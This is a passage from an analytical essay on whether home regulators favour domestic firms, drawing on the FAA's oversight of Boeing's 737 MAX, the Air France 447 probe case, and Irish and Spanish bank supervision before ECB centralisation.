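| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 (airline flights from January 2023) |
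| Singapore | March 12, 2019 | September 6, 2021 |
| Australia | March 12, 2019 | February 26, 2021 |
| Britain | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| EASA | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 20, 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

The FAA was right that the other regulators had little data on Tuesday. They acted because two similar crashes of a new aircraft had happened within five months, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first. Either standard is defensible in general, but the FAA knew more than anyone else about why the first aircraft had crashed and had itself forecast more crashes, so it should have needed less further evidence than Singapore's regulator before acting.

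A 2023 report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had also recommended grounding the aircraft after the second crash. One had drafted an analysis that suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished it and managers never reviewed it, because the agency was waiting for better flight data.

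Boeing's chief executive also lobbied President Trump, telephoning him on March 12 to vouch for the aircraft. The call may have delayed the grounding by a day, but Trump announced it the following afternoon.

The FAA had grounded a Boeing aircraft before, in January 2013, when the 787 Dreamliner had two battery failures in nine days. Nobody had died, and the FAA acted before other regulators did, so a general reluctance to act against Boeing can't explain both cases. In 2019 the FAA had spent four months saying that trained pilots could deal with the problem, and grounding the MAX meant admitting that this advice had failed. The delay might therefore reflect an agency defending its own judgment, which would make a home regulator slow even if it had no wish to favor the firm.

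### Whether the other regulators had motives of their own

China had reasons to be hard on Boeing in March 2019. It was in a trade war with the United States, and its state-owned manufacturer COMAC was developing the C919, a direct competitor to the 737. China's later conduct is more suspicious than the grounding itself. Chinese airlines didn't resume MAX flights until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared the aircraft. The pandemic had cut demand for seats, which explains part of the wait, but relations with Washington were also bad. In April 2025, during another tariff dispute, Chinese airlines stopped accepting new Boeing aircraft, although no one claimed the planes had become unsafe, and some jets already in China flew back to the United States. Deliveries resumed in June after the two governments agreed to a truce.

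China's use of Boeing aircraft as a bargaining tool doesn't make the 2019 grounding a pretext. Chinese airlines had 96 MAX aircraft, more than those of any other country, and had to take all of them out of service. China was also right about the danger, and Singapore and Australia, which have close ties to Washington and no large manufacturer to protect, reached the same conclusion a day later.

EASA cleared the MAX ten weeks after the FAA did. That seems a modest delay for an agency that had promised to do its own review, and few European airlines needed the planes during the pandemic anyway. EASA is the home regulator of Airbus, which gains when Boeing can't deliver. If EASA had wanted to help Airbus, the easiest way would have been to find reasons to keep the MAX grounded.

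The FAA was the first regulator to let the 737 MAX fly again, but this is also weak evidence of favoritism. The home regulator has to approve the manufacturer's fix before others can validate it, so it will nearly always finish first.

### What EASA added

EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that the agency would approve Boeing's design changes itself rather than delegate the work to the FAA. EASA also reviewed flight controls beyond MCAS and sent its own pilots to fly the aircraft. This was far more than it had done in 2017.

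By the time EASA finished its review, the FAA had already made Boeing correct the main faults in MCAS, which now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. EASA accepted these changes and added two conditions. It allowed pilots to disable the stick shaker, a loud vibrating stall warning, if a faulty sensor had set it off, and it temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Canada imposed similar conditions. Boeing also agreed to develop another source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, so the aircraft would no longer depend only on two physical sensors.

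These additions suggest that the FAA was slightly more lenient than an outside regulator that had examined the aircraft properly. The FAA was under intense scrutiny by then, and the gap would probably have been larger if EASA had carried out the same review in 2017, but nobody can measure that now. American legislators later agreed with EASA on both the extra data and the stall warning, and made them compulsory for the whole MAX fleet.

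An international review also found fault with the original certification. In 2019 the FAA invited nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the EU, to join a technical panel. The panel concluded that the FAA had not had enough information to assess MCAS as a whole, because Boeing had spread the relevant facts across separate documents. Chinese and American officials thus examined an American product together during a trade war, but only after 346 people had died and the FAA had invited other regulators to take part.

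### The reverse case: Air France 447

If the FAA's mistake came from being Boeing's home regulator, Airbus's home regulator should sometimes make a similar one. It did, in a case that resembled the MAX.

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

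The icing was a known problem. In 2001 the French authorities had ordered airlines to replace an earlier type of probe on the A330. Pilots later reported losing their airspeed readings with one of the approved replacements, made by the French company Thales, and these reports increased in 2008. EASA, which had taken over responsibility for the design, reviewed the reports with Airbus and told the French regulator in March 2009 that the incidents did not yet justify forcing airlines to change the probes. Air France decided to change them anyway, but the first new parts reached it six days before the crash, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old ones.

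EASA and Airbus had graded the loss of airspeed data as "major" because crews had a procedure for it and most crews that had faced the problem had coped. Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS activation the same grade for much the same reason. Three months after the crash, EASA banned the Thales probe from the A330 and required airlines to fit at least two probes from Goodrich, an American company.

EASA had as much reason to protect Airbus as the FAA had to protect Boeing, and the French and Spanish governments held shares in Airbus's parent company. But the FAA, which had no stake in Airbus, hadn't ordered the probes off American-operated A330s either, and it issued an order only after EASA did. Favoritism is therefore a weaker explanation than a shared belief that pilots could handle a probe failure, combined with foreign regulators' habit of waiting for the home regulator to act. The comparison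 is imperfect, because American airlines flew far fewer A330s than European airlines did, so the FAA had less reason to study the problem.

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that both had been negligent, Airbus partly over the probes, but that it was not certain this had caused the deaths. Prosecutors appealed, and at a second trial in autumn 2025 they asked for both companies to be convicted. The appeal court set its judgment for May 2026. EASA was not a defendant in either trial, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal would settle whether it should have acted sooner.

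### The FAA takes powers back from Boeing

The FAA's conduct since 2019 shows how a home regulator behaves once a scandal has made leniency risky. It first stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which each aircraft needs before delivery, and gave that work to FAA inspectors in 2019. In 2022 it did the same for the 787, after problems with production quality. Boeing's ODA unit kept its other functions, including much of the work on new designs.

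Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions address what went wrong with MCAS. The FAA must approve the individual members of a company's ODA unit, and a manager who puts undue pressure on them risks a civil penalty. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The agency can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

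The law also barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern cockpit alerting system, the kind the FAA had excused Boeing from installing on the original MAX. Two more versions of the MAX, the small 737-7 and the large 737-10, were not ready by the deadline. Boeing's chief executive said publicly that the company might cancel the 737-10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. Congress lifted the requirement for both aircraft in December 2022. In return, it required the extra angle-of-attack data and the means of silencing false warnings that foreign regulators had wanted.

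The compromise may have been sensible, because pilots who switch between versions of the 737 could be confused by two different alerting systems, and the two required changes deal directly with what happened in the crashes. Still, legislators made an exception to their own rule after only two years, when the country's largest exporter was about to lose a major product because of it.

### The door plug and the 737-7 exemption

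On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the bolts needed to hold it in place. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, then stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production beyond 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA grounded 737 MAX aircraft one day after an accident in Oregon that killed no one, but took three days after a second mass-casualty crash abroad. By the time of the Oregon accident, the agency had learned from the criticism of 2019, and a hole in the side of an aircraft is harder to blame on the pilots. The faster response therefore does not by itself prove that the FAA cares more about American passengers, though a critic could read it that way.

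The accident also exposed a gap in the reforms, which had dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, while the missing bolts were a manufacturing failure. In June 2024 the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency's approach to Boeing before the accident had been "too hands off", with too many audits of paperwork and too few inspections. By then, five years had passed since the MAX crashes, and FAA inspectors were still issuing the airworthiness certificates themselves. The agency later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

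At the time of the accident, Boeing was waiting for the FAA to decide on an exemption for the 737-7. MAX engines have a system that heats the inlet to prevent ice. If pilots leave it on too long in dry air, the inlet can overheat and weaken, and pieces might break off. Boeing found the system did not meet the rules. In November 2023, FlightGlobal reports, it asked for an exemption until May 2026 so that it could sell the 737-7 with the old system while it designed a new one. Boeing called a failure "extremely improbable".

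There was a case for granting the exemption, since the larger MAX versions already flew with the same system and the FAA had told their pilots to limit its use. But the exemption would again have relied on pilots to guard against a known design fault. Boeing withdrew the request under political pressure in January 2024, after the door-plug accident and objections from senators. The FAA never ruled on it, so we don't know what the agency would have decided.

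The FAA did not certify the 737-7 until August 3, 2026, after requiring the redesigned anti-ice system and changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. It said its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had previously relied on Boeing's account of MCAS in these areas.

### Whether the strictness has lasted

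The FAA has been returning powers to Boeing since 2025. In May 2025, it renewed the company's ODA for three years. In September, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. In October, it let Boeing raise 737 MAX production, according to Yamat and Funk (2025) in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*. The new limit was 42 aircraft a month, according to AVweb's *MAX 10 Clears New FAA Testing Milestone*.

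On July 17, 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all of these certificates itself. Its main evidence was that, over eight months, inspectors had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued them. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes regaining regulators' trust as crucial to Boeing's plans to deliver more aircraft and challenge Airbus.

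Alternating weeks is a good way to test delegation, and resembles the arrangement that revealed the leniency of state bank examiners in the United States. If Boeing's staff had been approving aircraft too easily, their findings should have differed from the FAA's. But the FAA's announcement contained no figures, so outsiders can't judge how similar the findings were or how large a difference the agency could have detected. Everyone at the factory also knew whose week it was. And the test covered only the final check on finished aircraft, not how Boeing's representatives would handle a doubtful new design, which is where the MAX certification failed.

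A regulator should relax its oversight when a firm improves, so the return of these powers isn't in itself evidence of favoritism. But a captured agency would also return them, and would give the same reason. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the FAA still stops Boeing when doing so is costly, and the certification of the 737-10 is a recent example. On September 30, 2026, the FAA was holding up approval over a software fault that could affect automated navigation after a missed approach (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Delays 737 MAX 10 Certification Over Software Issue*). Five days later, it decided that the fault was not a safety concern because pilots remain in control when it occurs (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*).

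That reasoning resembles the earlier reasoning about the MAX, but it may well be correct here, since a navigation error is much easier to handle than software that repeatedly forces the nose down. The FAA also did at least delay the aircraft while it investigated. It certified the 737-10 on October 20. A photograph in Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) shows the Secretary of Transportation presenting the certificate to Boeing at its factory.

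In *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, Ryan (2026) calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, although Congress had already exempted it from the cockpit-alerting rule. The approval triggered the deadlines for the changes Congress had demanded in exchange. From October 2027, new MAX aircraft must have the improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false warnings. Airlines must fit both to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

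The FAA is also starting to loosen its wider rules. In June 2026 it proposed changes to its certification standards for airliners and engines. A Department of Transportation notice describes the changes as "deregulatory and relieving". The proposal suggests that the political pressure on the FAA has changed direction since 2020. But it covers every manufacturer, so it isn't a favor to Boeing in particular, and removing outdated requirements needn't make aircraft less safe.

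Foreign regulators have stayed cautious for longer than the FAA. According to *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026), Canadian and European officials were still validating the 737-10 in early December 2026, and Transport Canada had been flying its own tests near Seattle. Transport Canada expected to finish in early 2027. The first customer, the Canadian airline WestJet, can't put the aircraft into service until then, even though the FAA has approved it.

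## National bank supervision before the euro crisis

Banking offers a broader test of home bias than aircraft, because the euro area had many national supervisors to compare. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) rechecked their work. Ireland and Spain had two of the most expensive failures.

### What a bank supervisor decides

A bank lends mostly borrowed money. Its capital, roughly the money that belongs to its shareholders, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with €100 of loans and €4 of capital becomes insolvent if it loses €5 on those loans.

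The supervisor decides who may run a bank, how much capital it needs and whether it has valued its loans honestly. The required capital depends on risk weights, the percentage of each loan that counts in the calculation. In Ireland in 2005, a bank's core capital had to be at least 4% of its weighted loans. Mortgages had a 50% weight, so a €100,000 mortgage required only €2,000 of core capital. A supervisor can also demand extra capital from a risky bank, restrict its lending, fine it, remove directors or withdraw its license.

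Supervisors have the most room for leniency in judging how a bank values its loans. When a borrower looks unlikely to repay, the bank should set money aside, which reduces its capital. It can put this off by lending the borrower more money to pay the interest. A supervisor who doesn't want a local bank to fail can accept the bank's optimistic figures.

The first euro countries handed monetary policy to the ECB in 1999 but kept bank supervision. Under EU law, a bank licensed in one country could open branches in all the others, and its home supervisor remained responsible for them. If the bank instead set up a subsidiary, a separate company in the host country, the host country's supervisor was responsible for it.

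Governments had a good reason to keep this power, because their own taxpayers would pay to rescue a failed bank. A bank's shareholders and lenders are supposed to lose money first, but governments feared that losses for lenders would start a run on other banks, so they often protected the lenders, many of whom were foreign. National supervisors therefore had a strong reason to be careful. But they also had a reason to be lenient during a lending boom, which brings jobs and tax revenue immediately, while any rescue is paid for years later.

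### Anglo Irish Bank and what the regulator knew

Anglo Irish Bank lent mainly to property developers and investors. Its balance sheet roughly quadrupled in five years, to about €100 billion in 2008. Larger Irish banks relaxed their lending standards to keep up. All of these banks borrowed heavily from other banks and from investors abroad, who can withdraw their money much faster than ordinary depositors usually do.

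At the end of September 2008, with Anglo Irish Bank about to run out of cash, the Irish government guaranteed €365 billion of bank liabilities, almost two and a half times the country's annual national income. Officials thought the banks were solvent and only short of cash. The government nationalized Anglo in January 2009, and the state eventually put about €64 billion into the country's banks.

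*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010) gives the best account of Irish supervision. Patrick Honohan was an academic economist who became governor of the Central Bank of Ireland in 2009, after the crash. His team read the internal files and conducted about 120 hours of interviews. As the new governor, he had some reason to blame the old management, but the team quotes enough of the inspectors' own reports for readers to judge for themselves. Secrecy laws prevented the team from naming most of the banks in these reports.

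In 2008 the Financial Regulator, the Irish supervisor from 2003, had 48 people in its banking department to supervise 82 institutions. In 2005 a team of three covered Anglo and Bank of Ireland, one of the country's two largest banks. A separate team of four inspected several banks. The inspectors noticed that Anglo broke its own lending policies, relied on borrowers' personal guarantees and made many interest-only loans. They did not rate any of Anglo's problems as high priority until April 2008. The regulator's staff saw Anglo's managers as perhaps "slick and buccaneering" but not as a large or imminent risk.

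In December 2007 the regulator examined how five banks handled loans to five of the biggest property borrowers. One developer refused to put his net worth in writing. One bank underestimated what a group of borrowers owed other lenders by about €1 billion, though the inspectors acknowledged that the figures might have been from different dates. Another bank had counted more than €100 million of its own lending to a developer as the developer's wealth. The inspectors classed all of these as medium priority, and their closing meetings with the banks lasted 20 to 30 minutes.

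These inspectors had found the evidence but did not understand what it meant. They were checking whether banks followed sound procedures, and nobody calculated how much the banks would lose if property prices fell. Honohan and colleagues found no sign that staff believed any bank was close to insolvency, even late in the crisis. Officials can't shield a bank from the consequences of insolvency if they don't suspect that it might be insolvent, so much of the failure looks like error.

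Some of it was forbearance, however. A longstanding rule capped a bank's loans to any one sector at 200% of its own funds. The regulator recorded violations and did nothing about them. In August 2000 an official described "failings at every level" of one unnamed bank and recommended tough action. For the next eight years the authorities wrote to the bank, accepted its assurances, found similar problems and wrote again. From 2004 the regulator could fine a company up to €5 million, but before the crisis it did not penalize any bank for breaking prudential rules, which are meant to keep banks solvent.

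### Deference to banks in general and to Irish banks in particular

Honohan and colleagues call the regulator "excessively deferential and accommodating" and suggest that this might partly have been regulatory capture. Banks could complain to senior officials about intrusive demands from junior staff, and the senior officials sometimes withdrew the demands. Career FAA officials described something similar in the agency's oversight of Boeing.

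The industry also defeated two proposed rules. The first would have let the regulator require directors to state formally that their companies complied with the law. Parliament had already passed the legislation for it. In late 2006 the regulator consulted industry groups privately and met strong resistance. After hearing from the industry, the Department of Finance asked the regulator not to proceed without further discussion, and the regulator dropped the plan.

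The second was a code of corporate governance. In 2005 the regulator asked 12 banks for their views on a draft. Banks in Dublin's International Financial Services Centre, which mostly did business abroad, were more favorable to it than the domestic banks. The regulator delayed the code and had not issued a version for banks by the time of the crash, although it issued one for reinsurers in 2007.

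These cases come closer to meeting the standard of Carpenter and Moss than anything in the MAX certification, because the files record what the industry wanted, whom it lobbied and how policy changed afterward. But the cases don't show that the defeated rules would have prevented much of the damage. Honohan and colleagues say that reasonable people could disagree about the directors' statements.

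The clearest evidence of home bias concerns capital. In August 2005 an internal memo proposed higher risk weights for the riskiest mortgages. The regulator hesitated for months before adopting them in May 2006. This raised the core capital required for a mortgage covering a home's full price from 2% of the loan to 2.4%, but new EU rules soon reduced it to 2.25%. According to Honohan and colleagues, one cause of such timidity was "unresolved anxiety" that Irish-controlled banks would lose market share. The regulator's own analysis gave it little reason to worry, since staff had pointed out that lenders licensed in Ireland made nearly all of the country's mortgages and would all face the same rule.

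On paper, the regulator was stricter with developers. From 2007 it gave speculative loans on commercial property a risk weight of 150%, and it said that no other EU regulator had used this option for commercial property. A supervisor that only wanted to help its own banks would probably not have chosen to do this. But Honohan and colleagues use an example to show that the increase was far too small.

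Suppose a property is worth €100 million. It has a 75% chance of being worth €120 million next year and a 25% chance of being worth €50 million. A bank lends €70 million against it at 9% interest. If the boom continues, the bank gets back €76.3 million. If prices crash, the developer fails and the bank gets €50 million. The expected repayment is 0.75 × 76.3 + 0.25 × 50, or about €69.7 million, slightly less than the bank lent. The bank loses €20 million in a crash, but a risk weight of 150% requires it to hold core capital of only 6% of the loan, or €4.2 million. Adequate protection would have required a risk weight of around 750%.

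Other facts suggest that the Irish regulator was friendly to foreign as well as domestic finance. The law required it to promote the financial industry as well as stability, although stability came first. Its chair and chief executive joined roadshows to attract foreign firms to Dublin. Several foreign-controlled banks in Ireland also lost heavily on their loans, so lax treatment was not limited to Irish-owned banks. Honohan and colleagues looked for corruption and found no evidence of it, or of politicians intervening for well-connected bankers, though they thought officials might have held back unconsciously.

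### The July 2010 stress test

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a recession. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body through which national supervisors worked together, published results for 91 banks. Its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reports that seven banks fell below the 6% capital ratio required to pass, and that they needed only €3.5 billion of extra capital between them.

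Both of Ireland's largest banks passed the stress test. Allied Irish Banks (AIB) ended the simulated recession with a capital ratio of 6.5% and Bank of Ireland with 7.1%, according to interest.co.nz. The Irish Examiner's *Banking stress tests expose seven failures, but AIB and BoI pass* reported that they needed no capital beyond what the Irish regulator had demanded in March. The test left out Anglo, which the state already owned. Four months later Ireland had to accept an international rescue of €85 billion, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Central Bank, using outside consultants to estimate loan losses, told AIB and Bank of Ireland to raise another €18.5 billion.

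The design of the 2010 test partly explains why banks passed. The test did not examine whether banks could keep borrowing, which was the immediate problem that autumn. It also counted capital that banks had publicly promised to raise, and it set a lower target than the 2011 test. But the banks calculated their own results in 2010, and their national supervisors reviewed them before CEBS made its checks. If a home supervisor had underestimated the bad loans, CEBS had little independent information to correct the estimate.

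Ireland's own earlier tests had the same weakness. In 2006 the Central Bank asked banks to estimate the effect of a recession in which house prices fell by about 20%, and none predicted a loss. Honohan and colleagues found that no Irish bank had a reliable model for such estimates. The Central Bank also calculated that if just over 5% of loans went bad and banks lost three-quarters of the value of each, nine of 12 banks would fall below the legal minimum for capital. It gave the banks these figures privately but left them out of its public report, which mentioned only that at least one bank would fall short in a milder case.

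Spain's conduct in the 2010 stress test is harder to explain as protection of domestic banks. The rules asked each country to include at least half of its banking sector, and Spain included nearly all of its own. Five of the seven banks that failed were Spanish savings banks. Openness served Spain's interests because it was trying to convince investors that its larger banks were sound, but it still published results that embarrassed domestic institutions.

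### Spain's savings banks

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders. Regional and local governments, depositors, employees and founding bodies chose their governing boards, which often included politicians. Regional governments had a say in mergers, while the Bank of Spain supervised solvency. By 2008 the savings banks did about half of the country's lending.

Baudino, Herrera and Restoy (2023), in *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain*, blame the savings banks' troubles on poor governance, weak market discipline, too much property lending and unstable borrowing. Santander and BBVA, the two largest commercial banks, had the same national supervisor and avoided a rescue. Political control of the savings banks explains this difference better than a Bank of Spain that was soft on all Spanish banks, which would not clearly explain why the savings banks did so much worse. Political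 control gave local politicians influence over loans to local builders, and it meant that a strict supervisor would have to confront people in government.

In May 2006 the Bank of Spain's inspectors' association warned the economy minister, Pedro Solbes, in a letter that property risk was concentrated at some of the institutions the bank supervised, according to Barron (2013), in *Durante años no se revisó la inversión de forma mínimamente eficaz*. The inspectors had also complained about supervisory procedures in 2005. The governor at the time was Jaime Caruana, who also chaired the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes international bank rules. The inspectors' decision to go over his head to a minister suggests that they had lost confidence in their managers. However, the association also represented staff in disputes with management, and it warned about some institutions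 but did not forecast the crash that followed.

On December 29, 2006, the Bank of Spain's head of supervision wrote to Caja Madrid, one of the largest savings banks, that its lending to developers had grown by 55%, and told its chairman, Miguel Blesa, to inform the board. The Bank of Spain's executive committee had approved the letter, so its leaders knew about the problem. Mercado (2012), in *El riesgo con promotores inmobiliarios crece un 55%. Dé cuenta al consejo*, reports that Blesa said he had passed the warning on. As in Ireland, the supervisor described a risk and then relied on the bank to deal with it.

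Since 2000, the Bank of Spain had also been stricter than most supervisors in requiring banks to set aside extra money in good years to cover losses in bad ones. The banks' later losses were much larger than these reserves, but the policy reduced their profits during the boom. That counts against the idea that the central bank always put their interests first.

An internal commission later found gaps in how the Bank of Spain acted on what it knew. The commission's proposals included a standard set of measures for each level of risk and continuous on-site supervision at every major banking group (Banco de España, 2013). Without standard measures, an official who wants to act has to argue for each step, and the supervised bank's managers and political allies can argue back.

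Spain has no public equivalent of the Honohan report on the years before the crash. The central bank published a long account in 2017, but Banco de España's *Briefing note on the "Report on the financial and banking crisis"* (2017) calls that account descriptive and says it covers the measures of 2008 to 2014. Outsiders therefore know less about why Spanish officials held back than about why Irish officials did.

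### Bankia's flotation and rescue

In 2010 Caja Madrid merged its banking business with those of six other savings banks, including Bancaja in Valencia, to form the group that became Bankia. Its chairman was Rodrigo Rato, a former economy minister who had also led the International Monetary Fund. In February 2011 the government raised capital requirements, setting a higher level for banks that had few outside shareholders and borrowed heavily on the markets. Bankia could meet the new rules more easily by selling shares to the public.

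In April and May 2011, a Bank of Spain inspector assigned to the Bankia group warned superiors by email that the group was not viable and that floating it would cost taxpayers money. Bankia went public in July and raised about €3.1 billion. Foreign investors showed little interest, and Bankia sold most of the shares to ordinary customers through its branches.

Ten months later Bankia needed a rescue. It had reported a profit of €309 million for 2011, which new management restated as a loss of about €3 billion. The state took control in May 2012 and put a total of about €22 billion into the group. In June Spain requested up to €100 billion from European rescue funds for its banks and used about €41 billion.

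In 2016 Spain's Supreme Court found serious inaccuracies in the prospectus and upheld refunds to small investors who had sued. But in 2020 another court acquitted Rato and the other defendants of fraud over the flotation, partly because the Bank of Spain and the stock-market regulator had approved it. The court did not have to decide whether the regulators should have approved it.

The authorities had a motive to approve Bankia's flotation, because money raised from investors reduced the amount the government had to provide. Refusing would have effectively announced that one of Spain's largest banks was too weak to sell. The authorities therefore appear to have protected a particular domestic bank, against the advice of at least one inspector. They may also have believed that Bankia would recover, as their superiors in government did. In either case, their leniency came at the expense of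 Spanish savers, so indifference to foreigners does not explain it.

Spain had already tried several rounds of mergers and new rules by then. Real Instituto Elcano (2021) argues that "decisive action" on an independent audit, full recognition of losses and recapitalization came only after European institutions became involved. As a condition of the rescue, consultants tested the Spanish banks in 2012 and found they needed nearly €60 billion. But the European institutions also made €100 billion available. A national supervisor has a strong reason not to measure a shortfall its government can't afford to cover, and might have been more candid with that money available.

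### The ECB rechecks the books

The ECB did not want to inherit hidden losses when it took over supervision in November 2014, so it first examined 130 banks with assets of €22 trillion, more than four-fifths of the banking sector in the participating countries. It carried out an asset quality review to check what the banks' assets had actually been worth on December 31, 2013. It also ran a stress test that started from the corrected values.

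Reviewers selected more than 800 portfolios, studied 119,000 borrowers and revalued about 170,000 items of collateral, such as buildings. National authorities organized the work but kept each bank's usual supervisor and auditor out of its review. The ECB wrote the method, and more than 100 of its experts, along with outside professionals, checked the results for consistency between countries.

The ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014) says that reviewers cut the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion and raised the total of their bad loans by €135.9 billion. After the stress test, 25 banks were short of capital by a total of €24.6 billion. Twelve of them had already covered the gap by raising money in 2014, which left 13 banks short by €9.5 billion. The table combines the ECB's amounts with Mondaq's count of the banks in each country.

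| Country | Cut in asset values (€ billion) | Banks short of capital | Shortfall before 2014 capital raising (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 12.0 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Greece | 7.6 | 3 | 8.7 |
| Germany | 6.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| France | 5.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Spain | 3.0 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Cyprus | 0.9 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Ireland | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |

Relative to the size of the banks' risks, the cut was largest in Greece and smallest in Spain. At Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank, the asset review alone reduced the capital ratio from 10.2% to 7.0%. At Permanent TSB, the Irish bank that fell short, it reduced the ratio only from 13.1% to 12.8%.

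Spain and Ireland may have done well because outsiders had already made their banks recognize losses. Maudos and Vives (2016) attribute the Spanish banks' success to the deep restructuring that followed the 2012 rescue. Greece fits this pattern less well, since outside consultants had examined its banks too. But its economy had shrunk by about a quarter, which made any estimate of what borrowers would repay very uncertain.

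The review is good evidence that national supervisors had accepted values that an outsider would not, but weaker evidence that they did so to protect their banks. The ECB counted more bad loans partly because it applied one definition in place of many national ones. It also stresses that it often changed values when a bank had broken no accounting rule. The €47.5 billion was only about 0.2% of the banks' total assets, though banks hold so little capital that small errors matter. On the other hand, the review may understate how lenient supervisors had been. The banks had known since October 2013 that it was coming, and some probably recognized losses in their year-end accounts before the ECB could find them.

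### Whether the property bubble, light supervision or the rules explain the failures

Supervisors in many countries missed the property bubble, and so did outsiders with no Irish or Spanish bank to protect. An IMF team spent two weeks in Dublin in March 2006 assessing Ireland's financial supervision. It called the outlook for the financial system "positive" and found that Ireland largely followed international standards. Honohan and colleagues believe this assessment would have silenced any remaining doubters at the Irish regulator. They also concede that British and American authorities were similarly passive. Home bias is hard to prove when an outsider reached the same conclusion about the same banks, although the IMF team could not inspect individual loans in two weeks.

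However, a supervisor can prepare for a crash without predicting it. By 2007 the IMF was reporting that sharp rises in house prices had led to sharp falls about 40% of the time. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of an Irish parliamentary inquiry, criticizes the almost universal belief in a "soft landing", which nobody had seriously tested. Irish banks were also unusually exposed to property and to foreign lenders. *The Regling-Watson Report*, from another official inquiry, accepts that global conditions contributed to the crisis but calls it "home-made" in crucial ways.

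Light supervision was also popular at the time. The Irish regulator followed a "principles-based" approach, which sets broad standards and trusts well-run banks to meet them. Britain's supervisor had a similar philosophy, and the British bank Northern Rock collapsed under its supervision in 2007. The popularity of light supervision explains much of the Irish regulator's general deference to banks, though Britain's supervisor at least intended to pursue breaches of its principles aggressively. It explains little about Spain, which had detailed rules and stationed inspectors inside its largest banks. It also doesn't explain why a regulator would worry about the market share of Irish-owned banks.

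EU rules on government debt were themselves flawed. They let banks give the euro-denominated bonds of any euro-area government a risk weight of zero, so banks needed no capital against them. The 2010 stress test repeated part of this mistake by marking down government bonds only in banks' trading books, although banks held most of them elsewhere. The zero weight made borrowing cheaper for governments, but it applied to foreign bonds as well as domestic ones, and supervisors who followed it were obeying the law. It helps explain why Greek and Cypriot banks lost so much when Greece reduced its debts in 2012. It has little to do with the losses in Ireland and Spain, which came mainly from property loans.

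## What happened when banks moved from local to central supervisors

The ECB's 2014 asset review found that national supervisors had accepted optimistic loan values, but it couldn't show why. The change of supervisor that followed provides better evidence, because only the larger banks moved to ECB supervision. Many companies borrow both from a bank that moved and from one that stayed under its national supervisor, so economists can compare how the two supervisors treated loans to the same company.

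### How the Single Supervisory Mechanism works

Euro-area leaders agreed in June 2012 to create the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), and it began work on November 4, 2014. Under the SSM, the ECB directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion of assets. It also supervises some smaller ones, including the three largest banks in each country and any bank that has received money from European rescue funds. National supervisors still oversee the rest, and the same capital rules apply to all banks. The ECB took over supervision of 92% of banking assets in France but only 67% in Germany, where small savings and cooperative banks hold much of the market.

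Each bank the ECB supervises has a joint supervisory team, whose leader can't be a national of the bank's home country. The other members come from the ECB, the home country's supervisor and the supervisors of other euro-area countries where the bank has significant business. Major decisions go to a Supervisory Board, which has a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and a representative of each national supervisor. National officials therefore hold most of the seats, but no country can decide alone about its own bank.

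The ECB was short of staff at first, and four months after central supervision began, its managers asked for 117 more posts. The largest banks got mixed teams immediately, but at several of the smaller banks under the ECB, the team leader was the only member who did not come from the home country's supervisor.

### How a bank's own model sets its capital requirement

The Irish regulator gave ordinary mortgages a fixed risk weight of 50%. Many larger banks calculate their own risk weights using internal models. For each corporate borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within the next 12 months and, under the more advanced version of this approach, how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula in the international rules converts these estimates into the borrower's risk weight. If the borrower has pledged collateral, the loan's risk weight is an average of the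 borrower's weight and the collateral's weight, in proportion to how much of the loan the collateral covers.

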